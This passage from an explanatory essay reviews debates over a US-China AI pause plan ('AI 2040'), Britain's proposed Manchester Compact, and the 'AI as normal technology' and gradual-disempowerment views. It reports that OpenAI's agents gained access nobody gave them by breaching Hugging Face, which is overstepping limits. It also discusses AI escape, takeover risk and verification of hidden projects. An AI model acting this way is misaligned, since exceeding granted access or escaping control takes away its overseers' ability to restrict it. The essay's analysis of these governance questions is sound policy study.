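Many critics say that the United States or China would never sign. Zvi answers that anyone who believes this should start working on an alternative, which is reasonable advice but doesn't make a deal more likely. Ryan Greenblatt gives a better defence, arguing that even a partial version with verification and strong transparency would help, and that a rough agreement could become a good one. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Since Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, the American rules would slow them too.

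*AI 2040* assumes that China will fear falling behind. A blogger's critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts this, because China is perhaps only eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, robots and electricity. Kokotajlo concedes that the argument for China signing a deal would weaken if China caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want one.

The same critic objects that the plan covers how to enforce a decision but not how to reach one. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. American experts want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue by telephone until China gives way. A country might refuse to leave its economy exposed to its main rival on those terms. Kokotajlo says the group debated adding more structure and would welcome a better procedure. He maintains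 that even this loose arrangement is better than the present situation. That is probably true, but a government would want to know the procedure before it signed.

Cotra is most enthusiastic about the transparency. In *total research transparency would be nice*, she describes how METR had to decide in advance which questions to ask AI companies, justify each one, and let the companies redact the answers. If outsiders could see everything the researchers see, they could find dangers nobody had thought to ask about and check compliance by looking. But she calls total transparency a "very tall order", because companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. She expects a weaker system of outside audits instead, and METR's work is meant to show what that could look like.

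Davidson's other large worry is that China might win the race if the deal failed, because under Plan A China nearly catches up in computing power and gets all the algorithms. He fears this could lead to a global dictatorship. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this danger.

Monitoring could also let governments read most of what people and businesses ask their AI systems, even if the rules forbade it. The plan caps the computing power on which companies must delete customers' data at the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, with no such guarantee. Kokotajlo replies that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that restrictions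 on consumer hardware would be considered only if production were heading for about twice its current level. These replies answer part of the objection, but nothing in the deal would stop the two governments from dropping the privacy rules together.

### Hidden projects and better algorithms

The two governments would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips. By the rule of thumb behind the table above, a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need about 19 times as long for an intelligence explosion, so an explosion that would have taken one year would take about 19. In the AI Futures Project's own model, a secret project would also need more than a decade. This is a major reason the plan doesn't involve waiting much beyond 2040.

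But researchers on the secret project could read every algorithm that the open projects publish, and a discovery that needed little computing power would help them most. Such a discovery could also undo the pause for everyone else. One participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* answers that such sudden leaps have been rare, and that nothing in the plan makes them more likely. The second claim is doubtful, since huge numbers of expert-level AIs would be doing research under the plan. Governments could keep these AIs away from research that makes AI more capable, but alignment research often produces knowledge that is useful for that too.

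Evidence of cheating would also need interpretation. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone has to decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. A radar station can detect a missile launch within minutes, but experts might argue for weeks over whether a training method is dangerous.

### If progress is slow, or alignment is too hard

The plan has little to offer people who expect slow progress. Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he doesn't know where to begin, and Zvi agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan. Alexander accepts that none of it matters if AI merely brings some useful inventions in the 2040s. In that case the deal would probably never start, because governments in the story act only after AI has dominated an election. The danger is that governments overreact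 to impressive but limited systems and set up costly controls for no benefit.

Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite worry. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and doubts that anyone would listen if the honest answer were to stop. He still calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. *AI 2040* allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but this safeguard works only if the people in charge can recognise that it is unsolved.

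Nobody knows whether the AIs held at expert level would have interests of their own. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would do 500 years of thinking in a five-year pause, all of it in confinement. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* notes that the scenario makes AI welfare part of its larger control system, so the people who confine the AIs would also judge how well they are treated. The plan includes preparing to trade with any AIs that escape or nearly escape. One reader asked why misaligned AIs should get a deal and aligned ones should not. Another answered that an aligned AI would mostly want what people already want, but conceded that the arrangement might reward the wrong behaviour.

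### What governments have said

No government has adopted any of these plans. In September 2026, all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles discourage new regulatory bodies for AI and ask governments to weigh the cost of delaying new products. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), from the same meeting, emphasises productivity and growth. The United States and China can evidently agree on a text about AI if it requires little of them.

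Britain wants something stricter. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
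- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute is highly uncertain but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute also sees no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

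None of the compact's four aims caps the capability of AI systems, so the compact as proposed would not hold AI at any stage. But it could establish some of the openness and inspection that a later pause would need. The institute plans to publish technical standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this December. The enikos.gr article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact will take and that it needs American and Chinese approval. It adds that Britain will probably start with private talks instead of pressing for anything substantial in Miami.

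The Manchester summit is set for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The company staff who spoke to Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement to begin by October 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

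## Would the change come in phases or spread gradually?

The plans for holding AI at one stage depend on its development having stages, and in most of them the turning point is AGI or something close to it. Several researchers instead expect the change to spread gradually, though only some of them find that reassuring.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean that AI is a minor invention.

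They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into stages that move at different speeds. The examples in the table come from slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Computing costs, and researchers who crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Developers have to learn what each industry needs |
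| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People take time to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, regulators and legislatures have to change too |

Progress at the first stage does little to speed up the last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In *AGI is not a milestone*, another follow-up, they point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year. That growth transformed the world because it lasted so long. At 3 per cent a year, an economy takes 23 years to double, but after 80 years it is more than ten times as large.

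If this is right, AGI is not a useful boundary. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be unmistakable, as the first atomic explosion was, or to change world politics at once, as the bomb did. No laboratory test could show that an AI system can replace medical researchers, for example, because that depends partly on whether society lets AI run experiments on people. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

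They also reject the idea that people must lose control once AI becomes capable enough. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials or directing an experiment also requires access, which people can refuse. The distinction is sound but less reassuring when AI can obtain access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached Hugging Face.

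Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening defences across society so that it can cope with harms nobody predicted. In May 2026 they compared this with nonproliferation in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has been enormously costly, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent barrier, and rival states can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions, and think tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they want a stronger justification when a measure acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A treaty to halt AI development would do the first two, so it would need a very strong justification.

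### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

The same newsletter essay shows that slow adoption supports only part of their case. Slow adoption is a reason to expect AI to affect jobs gradually, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the economy but rejects their view of the risks, which is consistent because the two views rest on separate arguments.

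They have also given more weight to recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they had barely discussed it because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, but they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

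In a later note about Anthropic's data on its own automation, Narayanan predicted that even if AI did all the separate tasks in AI research, it "won't be a phase change". He cites software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential, and thinks this will help them stay in control. His exception is a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, which he considers a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

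The exception closely resembles a phase boundary. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises anyone who predicts a phase change to stop saying "AGI" and name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research. When the milestone is named, Narayanan and the phase theorists agree about which event would matter, but disagree about how near it is and how quickly its effects would reach everyone else.

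Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that are specific enough to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, on questions of many kinds. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025, so the first prediction may not hold for much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This suggests that AI has more room to surpass people at persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though it doesn't refute their second prediction, because giving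 to charity may not be against the donors' interests.

### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradual change could still end in catastrophe. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. Pay for human work makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP. Governments need citizens who earn enough to pay taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI replaced the workers and the soldiers, rulers would have much less reason to care what people want. This already happens to a lesser degree in states that live on oil revenue, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing everyone else.

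The early steps might be pleasant. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 10 per cent. For every 100 units of output at the start, there are now 1,000:

wages before: 100 × 0.60 = 60

wages after: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100

Workers as a group are two-thirds richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

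This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. A company that lets AI make decisions outcompetes one that waits for human approval, and countries are under similar pressure from their rivals. Using one institution to repair another is also hard. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, the payments protect people who lose their jobs but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

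The threshold rules that companies and governments have adopted would mostly miss this process. A ministry could hand over a little more of its work to AI every year without any model reaching a new level of capability. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. They don't rule out a point of no return, which people could pass without noticing, and they list finding such tipping points as a research problem. They also suggest mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They expect these to be mainly stopgaps, because people gain more by evading a rule when it is more costly to follow. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

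Kulveit and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that serious change could come without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor see each delay between an invention and its effects as a chance to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues expect a long series of small decisions, each of which benefits whoever makes it.

The main dispute is over whether competition rewards human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, and regulation can strengthen those reasons, as it has with self-driving cars. Their argument is convincing as long as human reviewers catch enough errors to justify the delay they cause. It becomes less convincing as AI improves, and it would fail at the point Cotra calls supremacy, where removing people raises output. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, observes that such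 scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anyone who expects AI to keep needing people at every important step therefore has much less reason to fear gradual disempowerment.

### A series of transformations

Genewein and colleagues doubt that the change will come all at once when AGI arrives, because progress might continue to accelerate. If it does, they suggest, society may go through a series of transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in many fields. They also allow that AGI might turn out to be a normal technology.

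One of these transformations, which they call "cognitive industrialization", could happen even if the best AI stopped improving, because the cost of running it would keep falling. Work that is now very expensive, such as finding and patching nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, would become a commodity sold by several competing suppliers. Attackers could buy it too, and defenders might have to spend more and more to keep up.

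On this view, the change still comes in phases, but AGI is not a special one. A government that prepared for AGI as a single event might be poorly prepared for the next transformation a few years later. The view also doesn't support a timetable of decades, because the series of transformations depends on AI progress staying fast.

### What the 2026 figures show

In 2026 AI use was widespread but mostly shallow. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, use AI. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting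 any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having access to AI and making real use of it. As an earlier example, they noted that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found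 no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will stop investing in people's skills before AI can fully replace them. A fall in early-career hiring would fit this prediction, but an ordinary hiring slowdown would also affect young people first.

The figures therefore support slow diffusion so far, but they can't show whether research inside AI companies will accelerate. If AI replaced all 10,000 technical staff at a few leading developers, employment in an American workforce of roughly 160 million would fall by 0.006 per cent, which no survey would detect. Gradual effects so far also don't prove that later ones will be gradual. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies.

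### Automation inside AI companies

Someone who expects distinct phases can accept all these figures and still argue that AI companies will automate their own work first. These companies can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, and their staff know how to work with it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's claim in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. If research accelerates at these companies, the rest of the economy could still be learning to use the models of 2026 when much more powerful ones arrive.

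The change could also be abrupt. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the debate, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on AI's progress in mathematics. He notes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern because it also rewards persistence in trying many promising ideas. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a research idea may require an expensive experiment.

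Narayanan's example of software engineering answers the figure of 80 per cent well, because engineers are still needed even though AI writes most of the code. The example is less useful against the wider argument, which is about what happens if AI also takes over the work between the tasks. In that case, slow adoption elsewhere would not slow the research down. Slow adoption would still offer some protection while AI depends on people for its hardware, though Cotra thinks AI might take control even then.

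Both sides therefore have reason to watch what AI companies do internally. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, supports laws that keep people in real control of AI development. But it warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, something developers have done for years. It would be difficult to tell real control from nominal control, since a company could keep a few people formally in charge of research they no longer understood.
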